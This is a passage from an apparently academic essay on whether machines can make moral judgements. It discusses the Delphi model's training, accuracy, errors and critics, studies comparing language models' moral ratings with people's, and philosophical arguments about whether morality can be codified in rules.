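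The approach follows the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements about many cases and then look for the pattern in them. Jiang and colleagues prefer examples to rules because rules tend to break down in varied real situations, and because writing rules gives researchers more opportunity to put in their own values. They concede that using examples still involves some value choices.

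Delphi's developers started from UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 that some of them had already trained on common-sense questions. Moral judgements can require common sense. Judging whether it is wrong to dare a child to touch a socket with a coin, for example, requires knowing what electricity does. The developers then trained the model on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours, going through the data four times. For a described situation, Delphi returns a class (good, bad or a matter of discretion) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

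Jiang and colleagues give these accuracies on held-out examples from the Norm Bank:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% |

The comparison favours Delphi because it was trained on over a million judgements of the kind in the test. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points, which suggests that much of its deficit came from not having seen what kind of answer counted as correct. Examples would probably have raised GPT-4's score too.

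The 92.8% figure comes from crowdworkers who read 1,000 of Delphi's answers and judged whether each was plausible, with a majority of three deciding. Raters may have been lenient, since someone who would have called an act "fine" may still accept "it's rude" as plausible, but this cannot explain much of the score because an automatic comparison with the recorded labels gave a similar result, 93.2%. With 0.1% of the training data, or roughly 1,700 examples, Delphi reached 86.9%. The remaining 99.9% added about six points, so most of what Delphi needed for the test must have come from its earlier training on ordinary text and common sense.

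### How context changed Delphi's verdicts

The clearest advance over the formulas was Delphi's response to added detail.

| Query | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | It's wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | It's okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |
| Exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child | It's wrong |
| Throwing a ball | It's okay |
| Throwing a metal ball | It's dangerous |
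| Throwing a meat ball | It's rude |

A formula with fixed weights could produce the first four answers. If killing a bear counted −1, exploding a nuclear bomb −10 and saving a child +3, saving the child would justify killing the bear but not exploding the bomb. But a psychologist would have to think of bears, bombs and meat balls before writing the formula, which Delphi's makers did not have to do.

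To test this ability more systematically, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that added context to simple acts. Delphi's accuracy was 16.1 points higher than GPT-3's. Whenever the added context made people's judgements more or less favourable, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also moved by the right amount.

### Known errors and attempted repairs

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of the 8,094 sentences, most often those about poor or homeless people or people from regions in conflict. The share fell to 0.2% when "should have the right" replaced "have the right". The test may therefore count as prejudice some answers that describe how the world treats poor people.

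Delphi's knowledge of other cultures was uneven. It correctly labelled kissing on the cheek as a greeting normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also labelled eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive. It also had trouble with unusual combinations that people judge easily. Jiang and colleagues give the example of "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which requires weighing a small benefit against a vast harm.

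Delphi's developers tried two ways to reduce its errors. For the first, Delphi+, they paid people to check and correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about race or gender, and trained the model on the results. Its error rate on the rights test fell to 0.7%, or 0.1% when the test statements used "should".

The second repair, a hybrid system, combines Delphi's verdicts with rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it splits the act into "shooting a bear" and "save your child", rephrases the whole in several ways, collects Delphi's verdict on each version and each part, and applies the rules. It then searches for the largest set of verdicts that do not contradict one another, giving verdicts on the whole act three times the weight of the others, and takes the majority.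 Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on difficult, morally charged queries from the website and fell by 2.0 points on the Norm Bank. The gain is modest for such a complex system, but users can see which verdicts and rules produced each result.

Fraser and colleagues found another error in an outside test. They asked Delphi (version 1.0.4) to judge 16 descriptions of people breaking a mere convention, such as a man who puts ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. People had rated these acts 0.2 on average on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Delphi called 11 of them wrong, including the ketchup. Jiang and colleagues deliberately mixed moral and social norms in the Norm Bank because they side with psychologists who see no coherent boundary between the two, though the people who rated these acts evidently drew one.

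Fraser and colleagues also tested Delphi on the lever and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. Delphi accepted pulling the switch and rejected pushing the man, as most people do. Mikhail would explain this difference by the structure of the two acts, but Fraser and colleagues suspect that the more violent words "push him" caused it. Delphi also rejected all eight of the other sacrifices they described, so it had not learned a general rule that one life may be sacrificed to save several.

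### Averaged opinion and accountability

The most thorough criticism of the project came from Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They were responding to the 2021 version of Delphi, but they object to any model that computes moral verdicts from text. They note that when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can come very close, because the ox has a weight and the guesses scatter around it. A moral majority may instead share a prejudice, which averaging preserves, such as the hostility to Roma people that most of the population holds in some parts of Europe. They add that societies have changed their minds about slavery and homosexuality through dissent and debate, whereas nobody can argue with a model trained on the opinions of one moment.

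A single verdict also conceals disagreement among people. For "aborting a baby", an early version of Delphi returned "It's murder", and version 1.0.4 returned "It's acceptable". In a 2021 poll that Fraser and colleagues cite, 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal.

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people think. Talat and colleagues respond that "it's wrong" is a prescription, whatever Delphi's makers intend. They accept that a model could help to describe a population's views if researchers checked it against surveys and other established methods. Users will naturally take "it's wrong" as a claim about the act. Much of the dispute would disappear if Delphi's answers began with "most of our annotators would say", because they would then be claims about people that a survey could refute.

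The criticism is strongest when a machine acts on the model's verdicts. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and some of them used it in a separate study to steer agents away from harmful actions in a text-based game. In such systems, a prediction of what annotators would say determines what the machine does, so the distinction between describing and prescribing has little practical effect.

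The second main objection concerns accountability. A crowdworker who calls an act wrong can in principle defend the judgement or withdraw it. The trained model recombines many workers' judgements into new verdicts that none of them made or can control. If one of these verdicts led to harm, it would be unclear who was accountable. European data protection law lets people challenge some automated decisions, but Talat and colleagues think a challenge on grounds of principle would be hard if the moral prediction were made deep inside a larger system. They would rather make machines safe the way seat belts make cars safer, without any moral reasoning in the machine.

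The 2025 article cites their paper among the arguments that moral disagreement makes the enterprise "a fool's errand". It responds with evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that societies agree on a good deal. This fairly answers anyone who thinks there is no common morality to learn, but it doesn't answer the point about averages, since a view can be unanimous and wrong. Rawls's later work offers a better reply. By 1971 he thought that principles of justice and people's judgements should correct each other, and the hybrid system is a first attempt at this. Someone still has to choose the principles, and Jiang and colleagues say they use Gert's as a demonstration, not an endorsement.

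Jiang and colleagues offer less on accountability. A person who wanted to contest one of the hybrid system's verdicts could trace where it came from, but the article does not settle who would have to answer her. They call Delphi an experiment that "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday decisions, and they leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a successor should ever give moral advice.

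### Why correlations with human ratings run high

General language models can closely match people's moral ratings without special training on moral verdicts. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios with people's average ratings and reported a correlation of 0.95. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but people still cite the result as evidence that language models judge as people do. Several things can inflate such a correlation.

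Averaging over raters can raise a model's correlation with human judgements. Suppose the scenarios' average ratings have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of 2, and individuals' ratings of a scenario also typically differ from its average by 2. A model that always returned the exact average would correlate with one person's ratings at 2 / √(2² + 2²) = 0.71. Averaging the ratings of 100 people shrinks the personal differences to about 0.2 and raises the same model's correlation to 2 / √(2² + 0.2²) = 0.995. The average is the right target for predicting the typical verdict, but a correlation of 0.95 with it does not mean that the model can stand in for any particular person or for the spread of opinion.

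*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) collected new ratings from people and GPT-4o-mini for 30 of the scenarios in the 2023 study. One scenario describes a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People's ratings averaged 2.56, with a standard deviation of 1.46, while GPT-4o-mini's averaged 3.7, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The model rated the act more favourably than people did and gave nearly the same answer every time. A correlation between average ratings would not detect a uniform upward shift or the lack of variation.

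A wide range of scenarios has a similar effect. Suppose half the scenarios are plainly good, with average ratings around +3, and half are plainly bad, with averages around −3, and the averages within each half have a standard deviation of 0.7. A program that answers +3 to everything good and −3 to everything bad gives a rude remark and a murder the same rating, but its correlation with people's averages is 3 / √(3² + 0.7²) = 0.97. Overall figures can also hide differences between kinds of scenario. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) gave language models a standard set of dilemmas and found that their mismatch with people depended on the type of scenario.

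The 2023 study took its scenarios from published psychology papers, some of them years old. The training data may have included the scenarios and perhaps tables of their average ratings. If so, a model could have partly reproduced those ratings, and researchers can't tell from the correlation alone how much this happened. They can rule it out only by writing new scenarios and collecting new ratings.

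### Moral foundations

Averages over all kinds of wrongdoing can also hide a consistent slant. Researchers often look for one using moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. It traces moral judgements to basic concerns with care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. In the United States, liberals tend to put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all the concerns more equally.

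In 2022, Fraser and colleagues adapted questionnaires based on this and other theories for Delphi. Care and fairness ranked highest and loyalty lowest, a pattern typical of young, liberal, educated Westerners, as the annotators probably were. The ranking is only approximate because Delphi's answers changed with the phrasing of the questions.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared 21 general models with a US baseline, using 116 vignettes that Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. Each vignette describes a violation of one moral foundation. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, rated each violation from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong").

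The models generally ranked the foundations much as people did, but on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was widest for loyalty. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline than the smaller and earlier ones. This counts against the idea that models just repeat published averages, since the vignettes had been public for a decade and better recall would have brought the newer models closer.

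Kirgis rightly calls the results preliminary. The study has one human sample and few questions, and it cannot show what caused the drift. One cause he suggests is that companies train their models to be honest, and loyalty often conflicts with honesty. He describes the baseline as nationally representative, but Fraser and colleagues, who took vignettes from the same 2015 paper, report that its respondents were 330 people aged 18 to 40. If this was the same sample, the models may be even further from the public as a whole than the study found, because older Americans tend to care about more of the foundations. All 21 models are now several generations old.

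The baseline records what people think, so distance from it is not necessarily a moral defect. The distance also doesn't prove that capable models are worse at predicting people, because Kirgis asked each model how wrong an act was, not how wrong Americans would find it, and a model's answers to the two questions could differ.

Other researchers look for the foundations inside the network. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, half of them base models with pretraining only and half with further training to follow instructions. They fed each model vignettes about one foundation, recorded its internal activity and subtracted the average activity for other vignettes. The difference is a direction for that foundation in the space of possible activity. They then checked whether Reddit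 posts that people had labelled as concerning loyalty, for example, lay further along the loyalty direction than posts about ordinary social norms.

In all seven base models, the scores separated posts with a foundation's label from posts without it for all five foundations tested (liberty was not among them). The distinctions therefore arise from ordinary text, before any company trains a model to behave well. Later training strengthened some and weakened others. The separation was sometimes slight. AUC is the chance that a random post with the label scores higher than a random post without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Yu and colleagues report that it was above 0.55 throughout.

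Yu and colleagues used a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler components. They found that the components most closely matching the moral foundations were in the middle layers of the Llama models, but in the last layers of the larger Qwen model. In one Llama model, care divided into separate components for physical suffering and emotional distress.

A direction that separates loyalty posts from others might be picking up their subject matter, such as families and teams, just as a brain decoder might. Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether the directions influence a model's answers, using the equivalent of the experiment with magnetic pulses. They added a foundation's direction to a model's activity while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's endorsement of that foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the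 amount added.

Yu and colleagues go too far in taking their findings as support for the theory that human morality has several foundations and does not reduce to a concern about harm. The vignettes they used to find the directions were written to illustrate separate foundations, and people may talk differently about disloyalty and cruelty even if they condemn both for the harm they do. The findings are also compatible with the single pathway for all good-or-bad judgements that *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* traced, since a network can distinguish kinds of wrong and still use one pathway to classify them all as bad.

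### Typical verdicts on typical descriptions

Delphi's score on the Norm Bank is good evidence that a model can predict how a certain population would typically judge the kinds of descriptions the Norm Bank contains. Extending that claim to situations in general would require a representative sample of situations. Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone could say what such a sample would look like, let alone show that the Norm Bank is one. There is no list of the situations in which people have to decide what to do, comparable to the register from which election pollsters can draw voters.

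A model that correctly predicts how people judge a description may not predict how they respond to the situation itself. Talat and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which people made different choices in moral dilemmas when they acted in virtual reality than when they read about them.

Whoever writes a description also does part of the judging for the model, by choosing which facts matter. "Killing a bear to save a child" gives the act and the one fact that excuses it. A user who asked Delphi about the surprise party would likewise have to include Ada's remark about crowds. Current language models could in principle find the remark themselves by reading the whole conversation in which she made it, but a benchmark of one-line situations does not test whether they would.

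## The argument that moral judgement cannot be put into rules

Each failure described so far belongs to one model, and a better model might avoid it. Some philosophers have argued that any model built on rules must fail somewhere. They deny codifiability, which is the possibility of stating what morality requires in a finite set of rules that can be applied without further judgement. Critics of machine ethics often go further and conclude that no algorithm can cope with real situations. Set out in full, their argument runs:

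1. What it is right to do depends on the details of the situation, and these can vary without limit.
2. Any finite set of rules that people can apply without further judgement will therefore give the wrong answer in some situations.
3. So nobody can put what morality requires into such a set of rules.
4. Every algorithm is such a set of rules.
5. So every algorithm will judge some situations wrongly.

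The case for the first three statements is much older than computers. The fourth comes from the debate about machines and needs its own defence.

### Rules that hold for the most part

Aristotle thought that generalisations about conduct hold only "for the most part". According to a note in the Standard Ebooks edition of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the Greek phrase covers both what is generally but not universally true and what is probable but not certain. A program can handle an uncertain rule by attaching a probability to its verdict, but if the rule has real exceptions, the program has to detect them when they occur.

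For Aristotle, recognising them takes practical wisdom, which requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not make anybody healthy. Someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome has a better chance. Deliberation can go wrong about the general truth (that all heavy water is bad) or the particular one (that this water is heavy). In a fitted formula, the first mistake would be in the weights and the second in the coding of the case.

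Aristotle also observes that young people can excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom, because practical wisdom requires familiarity with particulars, which comes only from long experience. A wise person has to perceive what the situation is, much as we see that a figure is a triangle.

Aristotle's argument supports only a modest conclusion. He thinks general knowledge is useful but not enough, and elsewhere in the *Ethics* he says that some acts, such as murder and theft, are always wrong. His emphasis on experience is also a stronger objection to formulas than to machines in general, since a system that learns from examples learns from particulars too.

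### The entrusted goods

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas applied Aristotle's contrast between necessary and contingent things to an example that dates back to Plato. In *The Natural Law*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he says that in most cases you ought to return goods that someone has left with you for safekeeping. But returning them would be unreasonable if the owner wants them in order to harm your country.

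Aquinas argues that adding conditions to the rule, such as certain precautions or a certain manner of return, gives it more ways to fail. A rule that you must return the goods in person and before two witnesses can still fail because the owner is dangerous, and it can now also fail because you are ill or because the only available witnesses are thieves. Exceptions can fail as well. "Return the goods unless the owner means to harm your country" gives the wrong answer if the goods are a box of family letters that could not help him do it.

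However, a rule that can fail in more ways need not fail more often. Suppose that the plain rule gives the wrong answer in 50 cases out of 1,000, and that an exception for dangerous owners corrects 40 of these errors but causes 5 new ones. The rule can now go wrong in two ways, but it does so in only 15 cases. Aquinas writes that the rule fails more often the further we descend to particulars, but the reason he gives supports only the claim that it can fail in more ways. That is a good reason to doubt that extra clauses will ever eliminate the errors, but not to doubt that the errors can become rare.

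*The Revival of Prudence*, Hibbs's defence of practical wisdom in Aquinas's ethics, adds an argument from regress. When rules appear to conflict, somebody has to decide which of them is relevant. If they use another rule to decide this, they need a further rule to decide whether that one applies, and so on without end. Hibbs concludes that people must have some basic capacity to discern which rules are relevant.

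The regress shows that a judge must at some point respond to the situation without consulting a rule, but that response could still be mechanical. A thermostat turns on the heating at 18 degrees without consulting a rule about when to apply its setting, because its makers built it to respond that way.

Aquinas also accepted principles. He thought that the most general ones, such as that we should do good and avoid evil, hold for everyone without exception. They have no exceptions partly because they are so general that a program could not work out from them alone what to do with the goods.

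### Going on in the same way

*Virtue and Reason*, by the philosopher John McDowell (1979), is the best-known modern argument that moral judgement cannot be put into rules. McDowell begins with a kind person, who notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. She cannot do this by attending only to other people's feelings. Sometimes an action will upset one person, but another has a right to it, and the right is what matters. To be kind in the right way, she must also be sensitive to fairness and, by the same reasoning, to everything else that can matter morally. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single complex sensitivity to what situations require.

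McDowell does not think anyone could write this sensitivity down as a set of rules. However subtle the code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong", even to an author who had not changed her mind. He offers little direct argument for this, citing Aristotle and saying that codification should seem quite implausible to an unprejudiced eye. He spends most of his effort arguing against the prejudice that people can judge consistently from case to case only if some universal principle guides them.

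McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who is learning to add 2 continues the series correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and insists that he is doing the same as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". An ordinary pupil's answers up to 1000 are also our only evidence that he has a mental mechanism that produces each number in turn, so assuming such a mechanism gives us no extra reason to expect 1002 next. McDowell thinks we are right to expect it anyway, because people share interests, reactions and a sense of what is similar. If even arithmetic depends on this shared background, moral judgement can depend on it without a formula and be no less rational.

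The example answers an objection to uncodifiability, but it does not establish uncodifiability, since everyone agrees that there is a formula for adding 2.

McDowell's account of virtue also conflicts with the idea of weighing features. In a formula, danger would count against a brave act but be outweighed by something in its favour. McDowell's courageous person does not see the danger as any reason to run away, because her view of the situation has "silenced" it. A formula can imitate this with an interaction that cancels a weight, just as the invented formula for lies stopped giving the driver credit for preventing harm to himself. But McDowell denies that anyone could lay down in advance which concern should prevail, even with a separate ranking for each type of situation. Someone may rightly miss a party to comfort a friend in trouble, though on another evening her promise to the host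 might matter more, and a wise person sees which fact is important each time. If McDowell is right, a system like COMETH, which sorts cases into contexts, will eventually meet a case that fits none of them.

### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy thinks moral judgement can do without principles. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he bases this position, known as particularism, mainly on the holism of reasons, the view that a feature that counts for an action in one case may count against it in another, or may not matter at all.

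*Jonathan Dancy's particularism* gives two examples. Telling the truth is usually good, but willingly telling it to a Gestapo agent would be regrettable, even if he only wanted to know the time. We should usually return what we borrow, but not if we learn that the lender stole it.

The case of the stolen loan resembles that of the entrusted goods, but the two can be explained differently. When the owner is dangerous, we can say that your duty to return his goods still counts, perhaps at +2, but is outweighed by the danger, at −5, for a total of −3. When the lender is a thief, a holist can say that borrowing the thing from him gives you no reason to return it to him, so there is nothing to outweigh. The difference shows once the danger has passed, when you should give the owner his goods and perhaps an explanation, but you owe the thief neither.

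Holism does not by itself rule out codification. The repaired formula for lies is holistic, because preventing harm counts in favour of some lies and not others, yet it can be written in one line. A defender of principles can also restate the reason more fully. Perhaps the reason to return a thing is that one borrowed it *from its rightful owner*, which always counts in favour of returning it. To get from holism to particularism, Dancy must also claim that no such restatement will ever be complete.

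Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate. Telling the truth might matter because of something deeper, such as respect for the listener, and that deeper reason might be constant. Crisp also finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. Garrett Cullity, in his contribution to Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discusses weak particularism, a middle position on which some features can switch between counting for and against an action and others cannot. Dancy's examples support this position better than they support his own, because a few reversals cannot show that every feature is reversible.

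According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, a chief motive for particularism is that brilliant philosophers have long searched for true moral principles without finding any that are widely accepted. This is weak evidence for particularism, since philosophers have not agreed on it either.

### Duties and defaults

Many people who believe in moral principles would agree that we cannot apply them like a recipe. In a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, Chappell (2005) therefore insists that particularism must be more than a denial that people should reach moral decisions "algorithmically".

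W. D. Ross, the translator of Aristotle, believed in principles of this looser kind. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude and not harming others. Each always counts, but others can outweigh it. In the case of the entrusted goods, your promise is a reason to return them, and the duty not to harm others is a stronger reason not to. Both principles remain true without any exceptions.

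Ross kept moral principles but gave no formula for weighing the duties against one another. Quoting Aristotle, he left the decision to perception. A model that adds up fixed weights is in effect Ross's theory with numbers that he did not think anyone could supply.

Another reply is that rules do have exceptions but can be treated as defaults, which hold unless something in the situation defeats them. Ordinary deductive logic cannot represent defaults, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. In a non-monotonic logic, new information can cancel a conclusion. Suppose Ann left a sword with Bob and wants it back. A program using such a logic would conclude that Bob should return it. If we added that Ann is planning a murder, the program would withdraw that conclusion without anyone having to rewrite the rule about returning things.

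Richter describes a system of this kind by Limarga and colleagues (2020) for dilemmas with self-driving cars, in which a newly discovered duty can override a recommendation based on consequences. He notes that the developers decided in advance that duties take priority, and that the system provides no way to discuss why they should. A more general difficulty is that the program or a person has to recognise that Ann's plan defeats the default. If the program uses a list of defeating facts, the list may be incomplete, as Aquinas would expect. If a person has to judge, the rule can no longer be applied without further judgement.

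### The pattern argument

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attack particularism more directly in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Two actions cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect.
2. People learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases.
3. If right actions had no non-moral pattern in common, the examples could not guide anyone in a new case.
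4. So there is such a pattern, and anyone who can apply moral terms to new cases is tracking it.

Particularists usually accept the first two statements, so the dispute is about the third. McDowell had already considered how people learn from few examples. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few instances and talks about why, and the pupil then manages new cases alone. McDowell agrees that this is remarkable, but thinks it would be no less remarkable if the pupil had guessed a universal formula from so little teaching. He prefers to say that teaching changes which similarities the pupil notices, and that this works because pupil and teacher share a human nature and a way of life.

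The two positions are closer than they look. If pupils come to notice similarities between right actions, there is a pattern of some kind, even if a creature without human concerns could not see it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument does not require that anyone can state the pattern, just as we can recognise a friend's face without being able to say what distinguishes it from every other face. Their argument is therefore a serious objection to the claim that morality has no pattern, but a much weaker objection to the claim that nobody can write the pattern down.

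Machine learning can find patterns that nobody has written down. Delphi predicted moral verdicts held out from its training well enough to show that they follow some pattern. Its score does not show whether the pattern holds in unusual cases, or whether it reflects what is right rather than only what people think.

### What nobody can state and what nobody can compute

The claim that every algorithm is a set of rules relies on an ambiguity in the word "rule", which can mean something people can understand as moral guidance, such as "Return entrusted goods", or an instruction with no moral content, such as "Multiply this number by 0.37". A trained network consists of a great many instructions of the second kind and contains no list of moral rules. Guarini, for instance, had to look for moral regularities in his network after training it, because he had not written any in.

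The argument against algorithms works only if "rules" means the same thing throughout. If it means moral rules that a person could state and apply, the entrusted goods and the Gestapo agent are good evidence that such rules run out, but a network is not a set of such rules. If it means any finite procedure, a network is included, but the evidence no longer reaches far enough. The exceptions to a one-sentence rule cannot show that a procedure with billions of parameters will have exceptions too. Uncodifiability alone therefore does not exclude trained networks. (It does not show that they will succeed either. The frame problem, the difficulty of telling which facts are relevant without checking them all, is a separate objection about computation.)

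McDowell allows for mechanisms, accepting that knowledge of a pupil's physiology might give us good scientific grounds for expecting him not to write 1004 after 1000. But he also imagines a pupil who writes 1002 and 1004 while feeling detached from what he is doing, as if habit had taken over from reason. Something is missing from the way this pupil produces the numbers, even though they are right. One could say the same of a network that returned every verdict a wise person would.

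Wittgenstein's pupil also illustrates a practical problem with networks. Any set of training examples can be continued in many ways, so two networks that agree on every example may disagree about the next case. People tend to continue in the same way because they share a nature and an upbringing. How a network continues depends on its design and training, so it may agree with people on familiar cases but not on strange ones.

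### Practical wisdom and training

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, try to show that the objection also applies to systems that learn. They hold that practical wisdom depends on neither rules nor generalisation, so machine learning cannot capture it either.

Groff and Symons start from Aristotle's distinction between people who merely have good habits and people who are also wise. A nice teenager wants to do the right thing and often does, but cannot always tell what an unusual situation requires. Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that engineers could train a system to this level on many praiseworthy decisions, and that it would consistently meet expectations in new circumstances. But they think it could go no further, because a trained system can act only on probabilities derived from its examples or on rules its makers provide, whereas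 a wise person knows when to break a rule and what to do instead.

Groff and Symons give examples of conflicts between values. In one, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, but has always wanted to hear the rock band Primus live, and going to the concert means staying away overnight. At least some people would forgive the broken promise. Groff and Symons expect a machine to be like an adolescent who bangs the table and insists that a promise is a promise. Another example is allotting medical resources, where respect for the individual should sometimes come first and fairness to everybody at other times. If developers trained a system on both principles, they ask, what would determine which one it applied? A third training set might settle that, but developers might then need to rank its authority too.

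Developers can avoid this endless series of training sets by training a system on whole cases in which the principles conflict, labelled with people's overall verdicts. By learning to predict the verdicts, the system also learns how people weigh the principles. For example, Delphi's answers about killing a bear varied with the circumstances, although nobody had given it a ranking of the values involved. The labels may still be wrong, and the weighing may not carry over to unfamiliar cases.

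Groff and Symons's concession also makes their argument harder to defend. Many new circumstances involve conflicts of values, and a system that reliably met expectations in those would already be weighing values as people expect. If they restricted the concession to routine cases, their claim that machines fail in the others would become a prediction that researchers can test. Their example of a system that cannot settle conflicts between its own rules is Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022, and it is poor evidence about current language models.

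The rest of Groff and Symons's case depends on what practical wisdom is. They say that by definition nobody can turn it into a program, because it is a power that does not consist in any regular connection between circumstances and responses. If so, a machine might give the wise answer every time and still not be wise. They deny that the obstacle is the length of the rule, since the rule is short and says only to do what the wise person would do. They tie their conclusion to an Aristotelian view of nature and admit that little of their argument will be conclusive for a Kantian or a utilitarian.

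Even an Aristotelian might want to know more about how people become wise. Aristotle thought this takes long experience, and anyone's experience covers a limited number of cases. If a wise adult does not generalise from these cases, Groff and Symons need to explain what else she gets from them.

Groff and Symons are more convincing about conformity. Machine learning systems are designed to give the normal or probable answer, and Groff and Symons expect them to be as vulnerable to the opinions around them as adolescents are. A model tested on its agreement with the majority scores lower when it disagrees, even where the majority is wrong.

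Other writers in this tradition separate good behaviour from virtue. Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, reports that Constantinescu and Crisp deny that AI systems can be virtuous but accept that they can behave virtuously. Schuurman holds a similar view and uses the term "virtue-by-proxy". Tabaczek adds that for Aquinas moral virtue necessarily involves emotions, which many people think computers lack. Lacking emotions might be a reason not to admire a machine for refusing to return a weapon to a dangerous owner, but it would not make the refusal wrong.

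### Asking for reasons

Richter argues that rule-based models and connectionist models (those built from networks of simple units) both leave out the social practice of justifying norms, in which people ask one another for reasons, raise counterexamples and sometimes give up a principle as a result. Developers have to fix the norm at some point, either in the model's rules or in its training data and targets, and the model cannot then question it. Richter's argument does not depend on a special power of the mind.

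Richter gives the example of a task called "Grab a Milk", in which a robot has to find the fastest route to some milk while attending to crying babies on the way. Wu and Lin trained a system on records of what people did, and it learned to attend to the babies. Richter objects that such training mainly reinforces behaviour already present in the data, without reflection on its purpose or justification. He also describes work by Ganguli and colleagues on how language models match "he" and "she" to occupations. The researchers could steer a model towards either an equal split or the actual share of women in each occupation, so the technique's success could not show which target was right.

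Richter's conclusion is more cautious than Groff and Symons's. He thinks that systems based on language models might take part in giving and asking for reasons, and might show some moral competence, but he first wants a clearer account of what that competence involves. Part of it is the imagination to find objections. For example, refusing expensive treatment to old people might look like a sensible way to relieve a health system until someone imagines being one of the people refused. Another part is understanding why an act is wrong, which is more than knowing that it is.

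Richter's argument bears on whether anyone should accept a model's verdicts, but it does not show that they will be wrong, since a verdict can be right even if the judge cannot defend it. A person who disagrees with a friend about the entrusted goods can ask for his reasons and perhaps change his mind. If she disagrees with a model that returns only "it's wrong", she has to find out what its developers assumed.

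### Matching verdicts or judging well

Most of these arguments are about judging well, and a model could match people's verdicts perfectly without answering them. Aquinas claims that returning the goods to a dangerous owner would be wrong, whatever people think of it. Groff and Symons are willing to suppose that a machine could meet people's expectations, but they deny that such a machine would be wise. Richter asks who has justified the norms behind a verdict.

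McDowell's and Dancy's arguments also apply to matching, at least for models with a fixed list of features. If nobody can list in advance the combinations of facts that people respond to, such a model will mispredict people's judgements as well as misjudge cases. For example, a model that gives honesty a constant positive weight would wrongly predict that people approve more of a truthful answer to the Gestapo agent than of a false one. A language model is less prone to this problem because it takes its features from the text. The pattern argument even favours matching, since it implies that people's use of moral words follows a pattern a model could learn.

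To train a model to judge well by the same method, developers would need verdicts from wise people instead of ordinary annotators. They would first have to decide who is wise, which also takes moral judgement. Aristotle considered Pericles wise because he thought Pericles could see what was good for people in general, but some people in the cities that Athens ruled would have disagreed.

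## The argument from computational limits

Exceptions to moral rules do not count directly against a trained network, because it is not a list of such rules. But it is still subject to the limits of computation, so some critics look to mathematics and computer science for reasons why machines cannot judge contingent situations well. They cite the difficulty of finding the relevant facts, the number of ways in which features can combine, the time an ideal evaluation would take, and problems that no procedure can solve. Several of these claims rest on theorems, but a theorem applies only to the problem it is about, and that problem is often quite different from producing the verdict a person would give.

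### Finding the relevant facts

The frame problem began as a difficulty in early AI. Programmers who described the world to a robot in logical sentences had to state what each action changed and everything it left unchanged, such as that moving a chair does not alter the colour of the walls. Philosophers now use the term for the broader difficulty of telling which facts are relevant.

Suppose Tom knows 10,000 facts about Ada, her friends and the room he has booked for her surprise party. At one fact a second, he would need almost three hours to check whether each one matters to his plan. He would also have to check combinations, because some facts matter only in light of others. Ada's panic in crowds is relevant because forty people are coming. There are 49,995,000 pairs of facts, and checking them all at the same rate would take about 19 months. Tom cannot save time by skipping the irrelevant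 ones, because he would first have to work out which ones are irrelevant.

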